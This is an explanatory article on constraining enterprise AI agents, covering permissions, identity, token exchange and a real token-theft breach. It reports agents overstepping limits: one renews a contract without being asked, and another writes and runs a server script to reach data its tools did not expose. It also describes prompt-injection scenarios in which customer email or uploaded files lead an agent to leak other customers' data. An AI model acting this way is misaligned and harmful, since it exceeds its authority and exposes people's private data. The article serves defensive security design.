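# Constraining, testing and trusting AI agents that act across enterprise software systems

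## What embedded assistants and cross-system agents are

Organisations mostly use large language models for office work in one of two forms. An *embedded assistant* is built into one application and works on that application's data, under its permissions. A *cross-system agent* is an AI agent that reads from or acts in several enterprise systems, such as email, customer records and accounting software, to finish one task. The same model can power either. The questions a firm must settle before deploying one depend mostly on which systems the AI can access and whose permissions apply when it does.

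Copilot in Dynamics 365 Customer Service is a typical embedded assistant. Dynamics 365 is Microsoft's family of business applications, and customer service representatives use the Customer Service application to work through cases. Copilot summarises a case, answers questions from the company's knowledge articles and drafts emails to customers. Microsoft says in its FAQ that it does not intend the output for use without human review. Its catalogue of Dynamics 365 features lists many smaller embedded assistants, including one that fills in blank form fields and another that helps reconcile bank accounts.

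Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is a cross-system agent. A user hands it a whole task, and plugins let it act in business systems outside Microsoft 365 (the suite that includes Outlook, Word and Teams). Administrators decide which plugins their organisation can use. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of the Fortune 500 use it, though that figure doesn't measure how much work they hand over. In October 2026, Google announced a comparable Gemini agent that works across Google Workspace, Slack and Microsoft 365. *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (Sood, 2026) reports that a business can give the agent its own identity and email address, but that only enterprise customers in a private preview could use it at that point. In the same month, Asana, whose software tracks projects, extended its AI Teammates to act directly in ten other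 tools, including Gmail and Slack, according to *Asana AI Teammates Now Act Inside 10 Enterprise Tools* (Cross, 2026).

A product's name is a poor guide to whether it is an embedded assistant or a cross-system agent. In June 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced a chat feature inside Dynamics 365 Customer Service that draws on both Dynamics and Microsoft 365 data. It appears in one application's window but reads from more than one system, so it counts as a cross-system agent. So does the Payables Agent in Business Central, an accounting product for small and medium-sized companies. Microsoft describes the agent as monitoring mailboxes for suppliers' invoices and preparing drafts for a person to check. The word "agent" doesn't distinguish the two forms either, because *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of a work agent broad enough to include a system that only answers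 questions. Employees can also switch from one form to the other partway through a request. In the current Copilot app, as *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) describes it, the software may recommend moving a complex request from Chat to Cowork, and it transfers the task if the user agrees.

### One billing dispute, handled both ways

The running example is an invented firm whose representatives keep their cases in a customer-records system, where an embedded assistant drafts replies. The firm also runs a cross-system agent that settles 1,000 billing disputes a month, or 50 per working day, using email, customer records, billing and shared documents. All numbers in the example are illustrative. Suppose a customer emails to complain that the firm charged her $90 twice in March.

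A language model only produces text, so both forms need more software around it. The *harness* is the software that supplies the model's instructions and context and carries out its tool calls. A *tool* is an operation the model can request, such as searching cases or issuing a credit. In the cycle Xu and colleagues describe, the harness assembles context and passes it to the model, the model proposes an action, and the harness carries out the action and adds the result to the context for the next decision. The model writes the equivalent of "search cases for this customer" rather than opening a database itself, and other software determines whether the search goes ahead. A firm can set limits at that point that apply regardless of what the model writes.

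**With the embedded assistant**, a representative opens the customer's case and asks for a draft reply. The harness gathers the case details and the customer's message. The model has few tools, and it uses one to search the knowledge articles for guidance on duplicate charges. The search runs under the representative's own login, so the customer-records system applies the same check as it would if the representative had typed the search. Copilot in Customer Service works this way. It enforces the company's existing role-based access (permissions attached to job roles), and Microsoft states that it generates responses only from data sources the representative can access. The model then uses the articles to write a draft, which appears in the email editor for the representative to correct and send. In its instructions for email drafting, Microsoft tells users to always review the text before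 sending.

The assistant cannot confirm that the firm charged the customer twice, because it cannot see the billing system. That system is the *system of record* for charges, meaning the firm treats its version as correct when copies disagree. The representative has to open billing, check the charges, and post the credit. That takes longer, but a single permission system has governed everything the AI did, and a person who knows the case has made every change.

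The cross-system agent starts work when the customer's email arrives, even if no employee has read it. The firm has standing instructions for the agent to settle billing disputes, but the details of this dispute come from the customer, who is outside the firm.

The agent reaches each of its four systems through a *connector*, software that exposes a system's data and operations to an agent as tools. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. Without such connections, the model suggests steps and the user carries them out, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). One such connector, Microsoft's MCP server for its Dynamics 365 finance and operations applications, lets an agent do nearly anything a user could do through the screens, according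 to Microsoft's catalogue.

Each system also requires proof that the caller is allowed to use it. An *access token* is a digital credential, usually short-lived, that lets its holder use a system within stated limits. In the official documentation of the Model Context Protocol, servers authorise callers through OAuth 2.1, a standard method of issuing such tokens without the application handling a user's password. In OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a request to the agent creates a task token bound to the agent's running software and to the person or system that made the request. The harness then exchanges the task token for narrower, short-lived credentials, each for a specific resource and action.

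In the $90 dispute, the agent reads the email and proposes looking up the sender in customer records. The harness presents a token, which the customer-records system checks before returning the account details. The model then requests the March invoices from billing, finds two identical charges, and opens the refund policy in shared documents to see whether the case qualifies. It proposes a $90 credit. Billing checks the token, posts the credit and returns a confirmation. Finally, the agent emails the customer to say the money is on its way. It has performed six operations in four systems, and each system has checked only the operations it handled.

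| System | What the agent does there | What the system checks | What the system cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Reads the complaint, sends the reply | Whether this token may read and send from the disputes mailbox | Whether the credit in the reply exists |
| Customer records | Looks up the account | Whether this token may read the account | Where the agent will put the account details afterwards |
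| Shared documents | Reads the refund policy | Whether this token may open the file | Whether the agent applies the policy correctly |
| Billing | Reads invoices, posts a credit | Whether this token may post credits of this size | Whether the reason for the credit came from an invoice or only from the customer's email |

Even if every check in the table works, the firm can still issue a wrong credit or leak an account history. The permission systems come from different vendors or decades, and none of them has a record of what the others allowed. If the firm wants a rule about the task as a whole, such as "credit only what the invoices support", it has to build that rule and decide where to enforce it.

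An embedded assistant therefore suits a task whose evidence is in one application and whose last step a person would take anyway. A cross-system agent is worth the extra risk when most of the work is moving between systems, as it is in billing disputes.

### Least privilege

The problem of giving a program the right amount of access predates language models, and much of the vocabulary security engineers still use comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The paper defines a *principal* as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so as the unit of accountability. For the embedded assistant, the principal is the representative. For the cross-system agent, the firm has to choose, broadly, between delegated access, where the agent acts on behalf of a named user within that user's permissions, and an agent identity with its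 own permissions and owner.

In the same paper, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of *least privilege*, under which every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces interactions among privileged programs and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone investigates a misuse of privilege.

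Neither form satisfies the principle automatically. The embedded assistant inherits the representative's read access, which may cover thousands of cases when the draft needs only one. Its short list of tools makes up for much of this, since it can write only a draft. The problem is harder for the agent because some disputes call for a credit and others only for an explanation, and nobody knows which until the agent has read the invoices. In the broadest kind of work that Xu and colleagues distinguish, the request does not specify every object involved, so the agent must work out which files, records and applications matter. Permissions that a firm fixes in advance have to cover this whole range, so they will exceed what most disputes require. Issuing tokens per task reduces the excess, but only if someone can say early enough what the task needs.

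A companion principle in the 1975 paper, complete mediation, requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Microsoft gave similar advice for agents in July 2026: each downstream system should re-check the caller's role and scope on every call and not trust the software that coordinates the agent to have done so. The host application does this routinely for an embedded assistant, but with a cross-system agent, an integration that assumes an earlier system has already checked becomes the weak point.

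### The confused deputy

Careful checking does not help when an outsider steers how a program uses authority it really has. The standard account is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper about a compiler, a program that translates source code into code a machine can run. The events, which Hardy calls "a nearly true story", took place at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

The compiler was stored in a directory named SYSX, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. It also wrote statistics on how people used the programming language to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing file was in SYSX too. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence,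 and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did and used its right on the user's behalf. Hardy traces the fault to a program that runs with "authority stemming from two sources", the user who invoked it and the licence it held for its own purposes, with no way to keep them apart. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written but became wrong when somebody later added the licence.

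Making the compiler refuse to write into other directories was impractical, because people had good reasons to send output there, and banning only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The staff added a system call that let a program "switch hats" to choose which of two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*. A capability is a single object that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. To send output to a file, a user would have to give the compiler a capability for that file, and a user without rights to the billing file would have no capability for it. A token that covers only one named invoice is close to a capability.

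The dispute agent is a deputy in Hardy's sense. It has the firm's authority to post credits, and it acts on emails from people who don't. If a customer writes that the duplicate charge was $900 and the agent doesn't check, the billing system will accept the credit because the token is valid and the operation is permitted. The embedded assistant also reads what customers write, but it has no authority over billing that a customer could exploit, and the representative sees its draft before anyone else.

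Language models make this old problem worse through *prompt injection*, in which someone places text in content the model reads to make it follow their instructions. OpenAI warns that retrieved documents and tool responses may shape an agent's behaviour as directly as the user's instructions do. Hardy's user had to discover a file's name and know what to do with it, whereas someone who wants to misuse the dispute agent needs only its email address and a sentence of ordinary English, perhaps asking it to attach another customer's full account history.

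### Permissions that are safe alone and unsafe together

A firm usually approves connectors one by one, and each approval can be sensible. In an example Microsoft gave in July 2026, an agent has access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each integration may look low-risk, but together they let the agent correlate data across the systems and take actions that no one authorised as a whole. Suppose a ticket describes a security flaw that the company has not yet fixed, and the repository holds the vulnerable code. An agent that can read both and send email could send them together to an outside address. Microsoft calls such access a common pattern but cites no incident or measurement, so the example does not show how often this happens, though the argument that combined access creates the risk is hard to dispute.

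A reviewer who approves an agent's connectors one at a time misses the routes by which the agent could read something in one system and use it to act in another. An assistant confined to one application has no such routes. The dispute agent, with four systems, has up to 4 × 3 = 12, and a fifth system would bring the total to 5 × 4 = 20. Most of these routes are harmless, and a few are the reason the agent exists, such as reading an invoice in billing and explaining it by email. But the route from customer records to email could also send a customer's private details outside the firm.

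An agent can exceed its instructions without an attacker being involved. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, so the payment passes those checks. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody had asked the agent to do. An employee would have recognised a new commitment and referred it to someone else, and conventional software would have stopped because no rule covered the case.

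Microsoft recommends analysing an agent's permissions in aggregate as well as role by role, and requiring fresh approval when a workflow changes materially. OpenAI wants tests of tool combinations to be treated as "first-class security tests". For a cross-system agent, this means reviewing all its connectors together whenever the firm adds one, including those approved long ago. An embedded assistant needs no such review while it stays inside its host, but it does once an administrator switches on a second data source, even if its interface looks the same to users.

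## Choosing how many systems the agent may reach

The software around a language model looks much the same whether the model has tools in one application or in a dozen. *Design and evaluation of AI copilots* (Furmakiewicz, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version at Microsoft, with a model, a system prompt that set its role, plugins as its tools, and an orchestrator as its harness. The worked example was a shopping assistant for retailers. Such a design doesn't stop a firm from adding plugins for more systems, so somebody has to decide how many the AI should reach.

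Microsoft now advises organisations to choose the lightest architecture that meets their needs. Patrice Pelland, an engineering manager there, describes the best one as "the simplest one that delivers value today". But some work has no value until it crosses systems. Although the embedded assistant is the simplest option for the invented firm's billing disputes, it cannot settle them because that requires working across systems.

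Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* describes a larger example, a retail bank where relationship managers used to spend weeks reviewing ten data sources to write a credit risk memo. With agents, productivity rose by 20 to 60 percent and credit turnaround time fell by 30 percent. Those figures come from a company that sells the models, but the case for wide reach doesn't depend on them, because an assistant inside only one of the sources would have left managers to review the other nine themselves.

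### Five designs from narrow to wide

At least three designs fall between the embedded assistant and an agent with tools everywhere. The table shows how each of the five designs would handle the customer who says the firm charged her $90 twice.

| Design | What the AI does | What a person still does | Who enforces the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant in one application | Drafts a reply from the case and the knowledge articles | Checks billing, posts the credit, sends the reply | The host application, under the representative's login |
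| Read-only search across systems | Gathers the invoices, refund policy and earlier emails into one answer | Posts the credit, sends the reply | Each source system, or the search tool if it keeps its own copy of the data |
| Fixed workflow with a model at some steps | Finds the disputed charge in the email and drafts the reply, while ordinary code compares invoices and posts the credit | Handles disputes that don't fit the workflow | The workflow's code, and the permissions each step holds |
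| Coordinator with an agent for each application | Passes the billing question to billing's agent and the reply to the email agent | Handles disputes the agents refer | Each application's agent, and the system beneath it |
| Single agent with tools in every system | Looks up the account, compares invoices, posts the credit and replies | Handles disputes the agent refers | Each system for its own operations, and the harness or a gateway for the task as a whole |

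**An assistant in one application** fails mostly because it cannot access data in other systems. For example, it may draft an apology for a double charge that never happened, and a busy representative may send it. It is still the right choice when the application contains all the evidence.

**Read-only search** fills that gap without letting the AI change anything. Microsoft's Fabric data agents, which answer questions about business data and take no actions, are a commercial example. The weak point is filtering. An agent that serves every employee needs broad access to the underlying data, so Microsoft warns in *AI agent orchestration patterns*, a guide for software architects, that every agent must withhold any data the current user isn't allowed to see. If the filter fails, a representative could read the payroll folder. Search suits work where finding the evidence takes much longer than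 acting on it. If a representative takes ten minutes to find the invoices and the policy and one minute to post the credit (illustrative figures), search could save most of that time with no risk of the AI posting a wrong credit.

**In a fixed workflow**, developers set the order of the steps and use a model only where the input is messy. A customer's email can't add a step, but it can still mislead the model about the amount, so the code has to check the amount against the invoices. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, advises firms to consider whether a workflow could do the job before they build an autonomous agent. A fixed workflow does badly when a dispute takes an unexpected turn, for example when a customer says a salesperson promised her a discount.

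Workflows also fail at the boundaries between systems. In the clinical pilot behind *GraphFlow* (2026), a design for workflows that software can formally verify, 97.08% of attempts to create an order in the health-records system succeeded. The $90 dispute takes six operations. If each succeeded at that rate, independently of the others, all six would succeed 0.9708⁶ ≈ 83.7% of the time, and about 163 of the firm's 1,000 monthly disputes would hit at least one failure. Retries would reduce that number, while a shared outage would make many disputes fail together. An agent making the same six calls would be exposed to the same failures, but a workflow's developers know every step beforehand and can program a response to each failure.

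**A coordinator** appeals to large organisations because the billing team, for example, can own and test its agent while other teams reuse it. Microsoft's *Orchestration Patterns for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a retailer that moved to this design. Its chatbot had sent each query to only one specialist module. One team maintained all the modules, and other systems could not reuse them. The new design turned the specialists into independent services and let coordinators call several for one request. A gateway between them checked credentials and traced requests. Early tests found that the new design added delay even in simple cases with two agents, though the engineers had not yet optimised the prompts.

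Each handoff is also a chance for misunderstanding. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. They give the example of a chatbot that passes on a travel request in plain text. The booking agent guesses the missing details and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. Similarly, a coordinator might write "refund the duplicate $90 charge" when the customer has only alleged a duplicate. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents exchange fixed fields rather than sentences. If the second invoice number were a required field, billing's agent would stop when it was empty.

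An agent can also get around limits on its permissions by handing work to another agent. Microsoft cautions that in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, a connected agent may have access that the agent calling it lacks. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem, with AI agents as both the caller and the deputy. Each application's agent therefore protects its system only if it checks who the request is for. Copilot Studio also passes along the conversation history by default, so the called agent may receive details it doesn't need.

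deVadoss (2026), in *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents*, considers several agents justified when, for instance, they have different accountable owners or need materially different permissions, but not merely because someone can name several roles in a prompt. The paper also compares architectures on 10,000 simulated tasks, and ungoverned systems get worse as agents multiply. That result is weak evidence, because the formula for success already subtracts a penalty for every handoff. Microsoft gives the same practical advice without the simulation, which is to start with one agent and split it only for a clear reason.

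**A single agent with tools in every system** avoids handoffs. It has the email, the invoices and the policy in one context and can change its plan when an invoice contradicts the customer. It suits disputes where each step depends on what the last one found, provided the firm has built checks on the whole task.

An agent connected to a system may still be unable to do the work there. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with either a catalogue of ready-made tools or a terminal from which they could call a platform's programming interface directly. On ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT requests, agents completed 11.5% to 18.5% of 330 tasks with the catalogue and 73.6% to 79.1% with the terminal. The catalogue lacked the tools for 210 of the tasks. Agents with a single general-purpose tool for calling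 the interface did about as well as those with the terminal, so the narrowness of the catalogue's tools explains most of the gap.

The short catalogue didn't fully confine the agent either. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent created a script and ran it on the server to reach data that no tool exposed. The results support giving agents capable tools, but they don't show that doing so is safe, because each task in the study stayed on one platform and none involved an attacker.

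A single agent can also leave a task half done. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an update to customer records that succeeds while the comment on the support ticket fails. In a billing dispute, the credit might post and the email fail. If the customer then complains again, an agent that doesn't check for earlier credits pays her another $90.

### A deployed agent with a narrow and a broad mode

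Some systems combine these designs. *VIVID* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of the same name for a city's state-owned tourism company, with 73 tools for work that spans departments and data sources. Staff can open it in a general mode, where it searches for a suitable tool, or from a page such as order management, where it starts with that page's tools and context. In either mode, a gateway outside the model checks the user's role and department before any tool runs. Neither the user nor the model can edit the authorisation details.

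An agent that starts from a page doesn't have to search for a tool, and that search was the main cause of failure in the team's early experiments. In the later evaluation of 283 requests, the right tool was among the top five candidates 88.77% of the time. When it was, the model chose it 82.45% of the time, and after a correct choice it filled in the arguments correctly 80.69% of the time. Multiplying the three gives the *strict success* rate, 59.06%, which counts a request as successful only if every step is right. The company used Qwen3-8B, a small model it could run on its own premises, so a stronger model might do better.

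An earlier version of VIVID processed 2,375 orders in three months. Average time per order fell from ten minutes to under two, the order team shrank from 15–20 people to three, and fewer than 1% of orders ended in error after staff checked and corrected the work. The evaluation and the deployment used different versions and different tasks, so comparing the evaluation's 59% success rate with the deployment's error rate doesn't show how many mistakes staff caught. Most of the test requests also needed only one business tool, and Fang and colleagues leave the gateway's resistance to attack for future work. Their results support using a broad agent under human supervision, but provide little evidence about one that completes long tasks alone.

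### OpenAI's three measures

The number of connected systems is a crude guide to risk, because a system that holds lunch menus counts the same as one that holds payroll. OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing deployments. The *reachable surface* is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible with the firm's controls in place. The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious action the agent can complete before a person or a separate control must decide whether it may continue.

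| Measure | Embedded assistant | Dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Every case the representative may open, and the knowledge articles; it can write drafts | The disputes mailbox, customer accounts, invoices and shared documents; it can post credits and send email |
| Effective blast radius | A false statement or another customer's details in a reply, if the representative misses it | Wrong credits up to the limit billing enforces, and private details sent outside the firm |
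| Maximum completed effect | A draft on the representative's screen | A posted credit or a sent email |

The assistant does better on the last two measures but not necessarily on the first, because the representative has broad read access. OpenAI makes this point about an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts responses. Requiring approval limits what the agent can send, but the agent may already have read a sensitive record, and the data could still leave by other permitted routes.

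The dispute agent's maximum completed effect is larger than a single credit. If the agent misreads the refund policy and nobody checks its work until evening, it can post up to 50 wrong credits, one for each dispute that day. The firm should therefore count everything the agent could do before the next person or independent check intervenes.

A firm can lower an agent's maximum completed effect without narrowing what it reads. deVadoss grades autonomy in five levels: observing, drafting, preparing an action for approval, carrying out low-risk or reversible actions, and carrying out high-impact ones. The dispute agent could read all four systems but only prepare the credit for approval. It would still save the representative from searching them, and its maximum completed effect would be close to the assistant's.

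### Counting disclosure paths

OpenAI also warns that access to sensitive data, combined with the ability to send things outside, creates a disclosure path. For an outsider to exploit the path, the agent must also read text that the outsider wrote. A firm can make a rough count by multiplying these three ingredients:

disclosure paths = sensitive sources × entry points for outside text × automatic outward channels

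All four of the dispute agent's systems hold sensitive data. Outside text enters in two places, customers' emails and a shared folder where customers upload evidence such as bank statements. The agent can also send text out unchecked in two ways, by emailing customers and by writing the explanation on each credit note, which billing sends automatically. That gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 paths. On one of them, an instruction hidden in an uploaded bank statement leads the agent to copy another customer's payment history into a credit note.

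The embedded assistant has one sensitive source, customer records, and one entry point, the customer's message. It has no automatic outward channel as long as a person sends each reply, so its count is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. If an administrator let it send simple replies by itself, the count would rise to 1.

Because the terms multiply, removing an outward channel is often the best way to lower the count. Replacing the free-text explanation on credit notes with a fixed form would halve the dispute agent's count to 4 × 2 × 1 = 8, whereas removing one sensitive source would leave 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. If a person also took over sending the emails, the count would be zero, although the agent could still read everything and post credits. Read-only search also has a count of zero, as long as its answers go only to employees.

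A count of zero doesn't mean that an agent is safe. The count covers only disclosure to outsiders, so it misses a $900 credit for a $90 error and a search result that shows one employee another's salary. It also gives the same weight to a path that exposes one invoice and a path that exposes the whole customer database. It ignores the chance of an attack and any control that would stop one. If a representative sends drafts without reading them, there is in practice an automatic channel that the formula doesn't count.

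The inputs are also easy to get wrong. If employees paste customers' emails into case notes, customer records become a third entry point and the dispute agent's count rises to 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. OpenAI notes that a connector that can only read today may be able to write after an update, so the firm needs to repeat the count when its connectors change.

For the firm in the example, the count and the three measures support splitting the work between a fixed workflow and an agent. Duplicate charges are predictable enough for a fixed workflow that compares the invoices in code and uses a standard credit note. Disputes about promised discounts or unclear contracts need an agent that can follow the evidence across systems. The agent could begin by preparing credits and replies for a representative to approve.

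## Giving the agent an identity and credentials

Before the dispute agent can open an invoice, the firm has to decide whose account it will use. Microsoft says teams consistently fail to answer this question cleanly. If nobody settles it beforehand, the question comes up during an incident, when the logs show which tool ran but not who authorised it.

There are five common options. The last column of the table shows what billing's log might record for the $90 credit under each.

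| Option | Who is accountable | What the AI can reach | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own session | The representative | Everything the representative can reach in that session | "Representative posted $90" |
| Delegated access | The representative for the request, the agent's owner for how the agent carries it out | Only what the representative's permissions and the agent's grant both allow | "Dispute agent, for representative, posted $90" |
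| Agent identity | The agent's named owner | Whatever the agent's own permissions allow, no matter who asks | "Dispute agent posted $90" |
| Shared service account | In practice, often nobody | Everything that any program using the account needs | "Integration account posted $90" |
| Mix of agent identity and delegated access | The owner or the representative, depending on the step | Changes from step to step | Either the delegated or the agent entry |

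The user's own session suits an embedded assistant. The host application's log may not distinguish the user's searches from the assistant's, but that matters little when the assistant can only draft. A cross-system agent using the same session could post a credit while the user was at lunch, and the log would record the credit as the user's.

With delegated access, the agent can do only what both the user's permissions and its own allow. Suppose the representative may read accounts, post credits and delete contacts, while the firm has granted the agent permission to read accounts, post credits and open contracts. Working for her, the agent can read accounts and post credits. It can't delete contacts, because its grant doesn't cover that, and it can't open contracts, because she can't. But delegated access needs a user, and many disputes arrive when nobody has asked the agent for anything.

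An agent with its own identity can work at any hour. Microsoft recommends giving each agent a stable identity with a named owner and a written purpose, then raising its permissions temporarily when a task requires it. But the billing system can then identify only the agent, not the person making the request. A trainee who isn't allowed to open contracts could ask the agent to summarise one, and the contract system would allow it because the agent has access. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, and to prevent it the firm has to check the trainee's permissions as well as the agent's.

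A shared service account is an account that several programs use. The firm might already have one for nightly reports and for copying customer addresses into billing, and adding the dispute agent would take minutes. The agent would also get whatever permissions the other two jobs need. If the password leaked, the firm would have to change it in all three programs at once, and nobody could tell from the log which program had posted a suspicious credit.

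For billing disputes, it works best for the agent to read the mailbox and invoices under its own identity, then post the credit with access delegated by the representative who approves it. That approval has to produce a credential. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) warns that a click in the agent's own window is not authorisation. The server that issues tokens should get the user's confirmation itself, for example through a notification on the user's phone, because otherwise billing has only the agent's report that anyone approved the credit.

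### What organisations do now

Many organisations use several of these arrangements at once. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on an online survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, ran in January 2026, with 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Asked how an agent's identity typically appears when it acts, 52% chose an application or workload identity, meaning an account for a running piece of software, which may host more than one agent. 43% chose a shared or generic service account, 36% a dedicated identity for the agent, and 31% a human user's identity, while 12% were unsure.

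Those answers add up to 174%, so they don't show what share of agents works in each way. Aembit, which paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, also has an interest in the result because it sells access management for AI agents, although the Alliance's analysts interpreted the data. Even a random sample of 228 would give the 43% a margin of error of about six percentage points. The survey is reasonable evidence that shared and borrowed identities are common, but it isn't enough to tell whether shared accounts are more common than dedicated ones.

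One headline finding in its summary, that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's, sounds worse than the underlying data. The figure covers every answer other than "very clearly", which 32% chose. In the same survey, 69% agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's action to its context or initiator. Strata (2026), another identity vendor, reports from a separate survey that only 28% can trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. This stricter test may explain much of the difference.

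A firm that uses delegated access still needs to name an owner for the agent, because naming a user in the log doesn't settle who is accountable. Only 6% of the organisations in Baron's survey hold the user who started an agent responsible when it does something unintended. The most common answers were security or IT teams (28%) and developers (25%).

The work of setting up separate credentials may explain some of the sharing. Half of the respondents estimated that authentication for a typical agent takes at least a day of engineering time, and Baron suggests that shared accounts become a practical shortcut. The dispute agent can post credits all day, so giving it separate credentials is worth a few days' work.

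### A delegated request, step by step

Delegated access across several systems depends on swapping one token for another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the standard way to do this. Software sends a token to an *authorisation server*, which issues tokens for one or more systems, and gets a different token back. The standard allows *impersonation*, in which the receiving system can't tell the agent from the user, and *delegation*, in which the new token names both. The dispute agent needs delegation because impersonation would produce the same log entry as the user's own session.

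Suppose the representative asks the agent to settle the $90 dispute, and the firm runs one authorisation server for both customer records and billing. The times and the case number are illustrative.

1. At 14:00 the representative signs in through the firm's *identity provider*, the service that handles employees' logins. The agent's software proves its own identity separately, with a short-lived credential tied to a cryptographic key.
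2. The harness obtains a task token that names the representative, the agent and the purpose, which is to settle dispute 4471. Neither customer records nor billing would accept this token.
3. The harness sends the task token to the authorisation server and asks to read the customer's account. The server checks that the firm's policy allows this for both the representative and the agent, then issues an access token for customer records.
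4. Customer records verifies that the token is genuine, in date, meant for this system and sufficient for reading. It also checks that the representative may open this particular account, then returns the details.
5. The harness can't use the same token in billing, because the token names customer records as its only destination. It exchanges the task token again, this time for permission to read the account's invoices. Once the invoices confirm the duplicate, it makes another exchange for permission to post a credit.
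6. Billing makes its own checks and posts the $90. Its log records the representative, the agent and the dispute number.
7. The tokens expire. The credit remains, so a mistake in it still needs correcting.

| Field in the token | Task token | Customer-records token | Billing token for the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Representative | Representative | Representative |
| Agent | Dispute agent | Dispute agent | Dispute agent |
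| Accepted by | Authorisation server | Customer records | Billing |
| Permits | Requesting tokens for dispute 4471 | Reading the account | Posting a credit to the account |
| Expires | 14:30 | 14:06 | 14:12 |

If the agent asks the representative a question and she answers at 14:45, all three tokens will have expired. The harness must then obtain a new task token, which the authorisation server can refuse if she has since moved to another team. Renewing the token causes an inconvenient delay, but it means the agent works under current permissions.

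The dispute number lets an investigator link related entries in customer records and billing. Without it, the investigator would have to match entries by their times, which is unreliable when an agent handles several disputes at once. Kasselman and colleagues require each audit record to include an identifier that links related events, along with the agent, the user, the action and the decision.

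In the design that Kasselman and colleagues propose, only the surrounding software may hold these tokens, and the model never sees them. A malicious email therefore can't make the model reveal a token, but it could still make the model request a harmful action.

An exchange also does not guarantee a narrow token. Under RFC 8693, the authorisation server's policy determines what the new token permits, and a careless policy could make it as broad as the old one. Somebody also has to translate "settle this dispute" into permission to read one account and post one credit. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to do this, but their draft does not cover the method. In the example, the harness solves part of the problem by requesting permission to post anything only after it has read the invoices.

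A token can be narrower still. Billing may consist of several small internal services that pass the request along, and an attacker who finds a copy of the access token in one service's log could use it to post a different credit. To prevent this, Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token for a *transaction token*, which is valid for one transaction with fixed details. A transaction token for a $90 credit would be useless for a $900 one. Fixing the details limits the damage from a theft more than a short expiry time alone does.

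### Stored tokens and the Salesloft Drift breach

All of this depends on a representative having signed in. If a customer's email arrives at 2 a.m., when no representative is signed in, the agent can request a token in its own name, or its software can keep a *refresh token*, a longer-lived credential that obtains new access tokens without another sign-in. Refresh tokens are convenient for vendors whose products must stay connected to their customers' systems, but a vendor with many customers accumulates many of them.

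Salesloft, a sales software company, held OAuth tokens for Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. The tokens connected Drift to its customers' other systems, including Salesforce, a widely used customer-records system. Salesloft said intruders had access to its GitHub account, where it kept source code, between March and June 2025. They then reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

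*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) reports that from 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce systems. They queried support cases, customer accounts, user records and sales opportunities, then searched the exported data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud services and access tokens for Snowflake, a data platform. Google also found that the attackers had used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

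Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told reporters that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The number that lost data may be lower. The attackers took the text of customer support cases from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare searched that text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them. Support cases often contain whatever customers pasted in while asking for help, as would the billing firm's disputes.

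The attackers didn't need anyone's password or a second login factor, because the tokens stood for sign-ins that had already taken place. Salesforce received requests with valid credentials for an application the customer had approved. Okta, an identity provider, reported that an attempt to use a stolen token against its Salesforce system failed because Okta accepted connections only from listed network addresses. A token tied to a cryptographic key would also have been harder to use elsewhere, unless the attackers had stolen the key too.

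An embedded assistant inside the user's session has less need for stored tokens, because it stops when the user signs out. If an outside vendor hosted the dispute agent, the vendor might hold refresh tokens for all four of the firm's systems. The firm should find out where the vendor keeps these tokens and restrict the network addresses they can be used from. For overnight work, the firm should give the agent its own identity instead of storing representatives' refresh tokens.

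Fixed API keys are worse than refresh tokens in one respect, because many never expire, so a thief can use them until somebody notices. In Strata's survey, 44% of organisations relied on such keys for agents. Kasselman and colleagues call them an antipattern, partly because a key doesn't identify the software that presents it.

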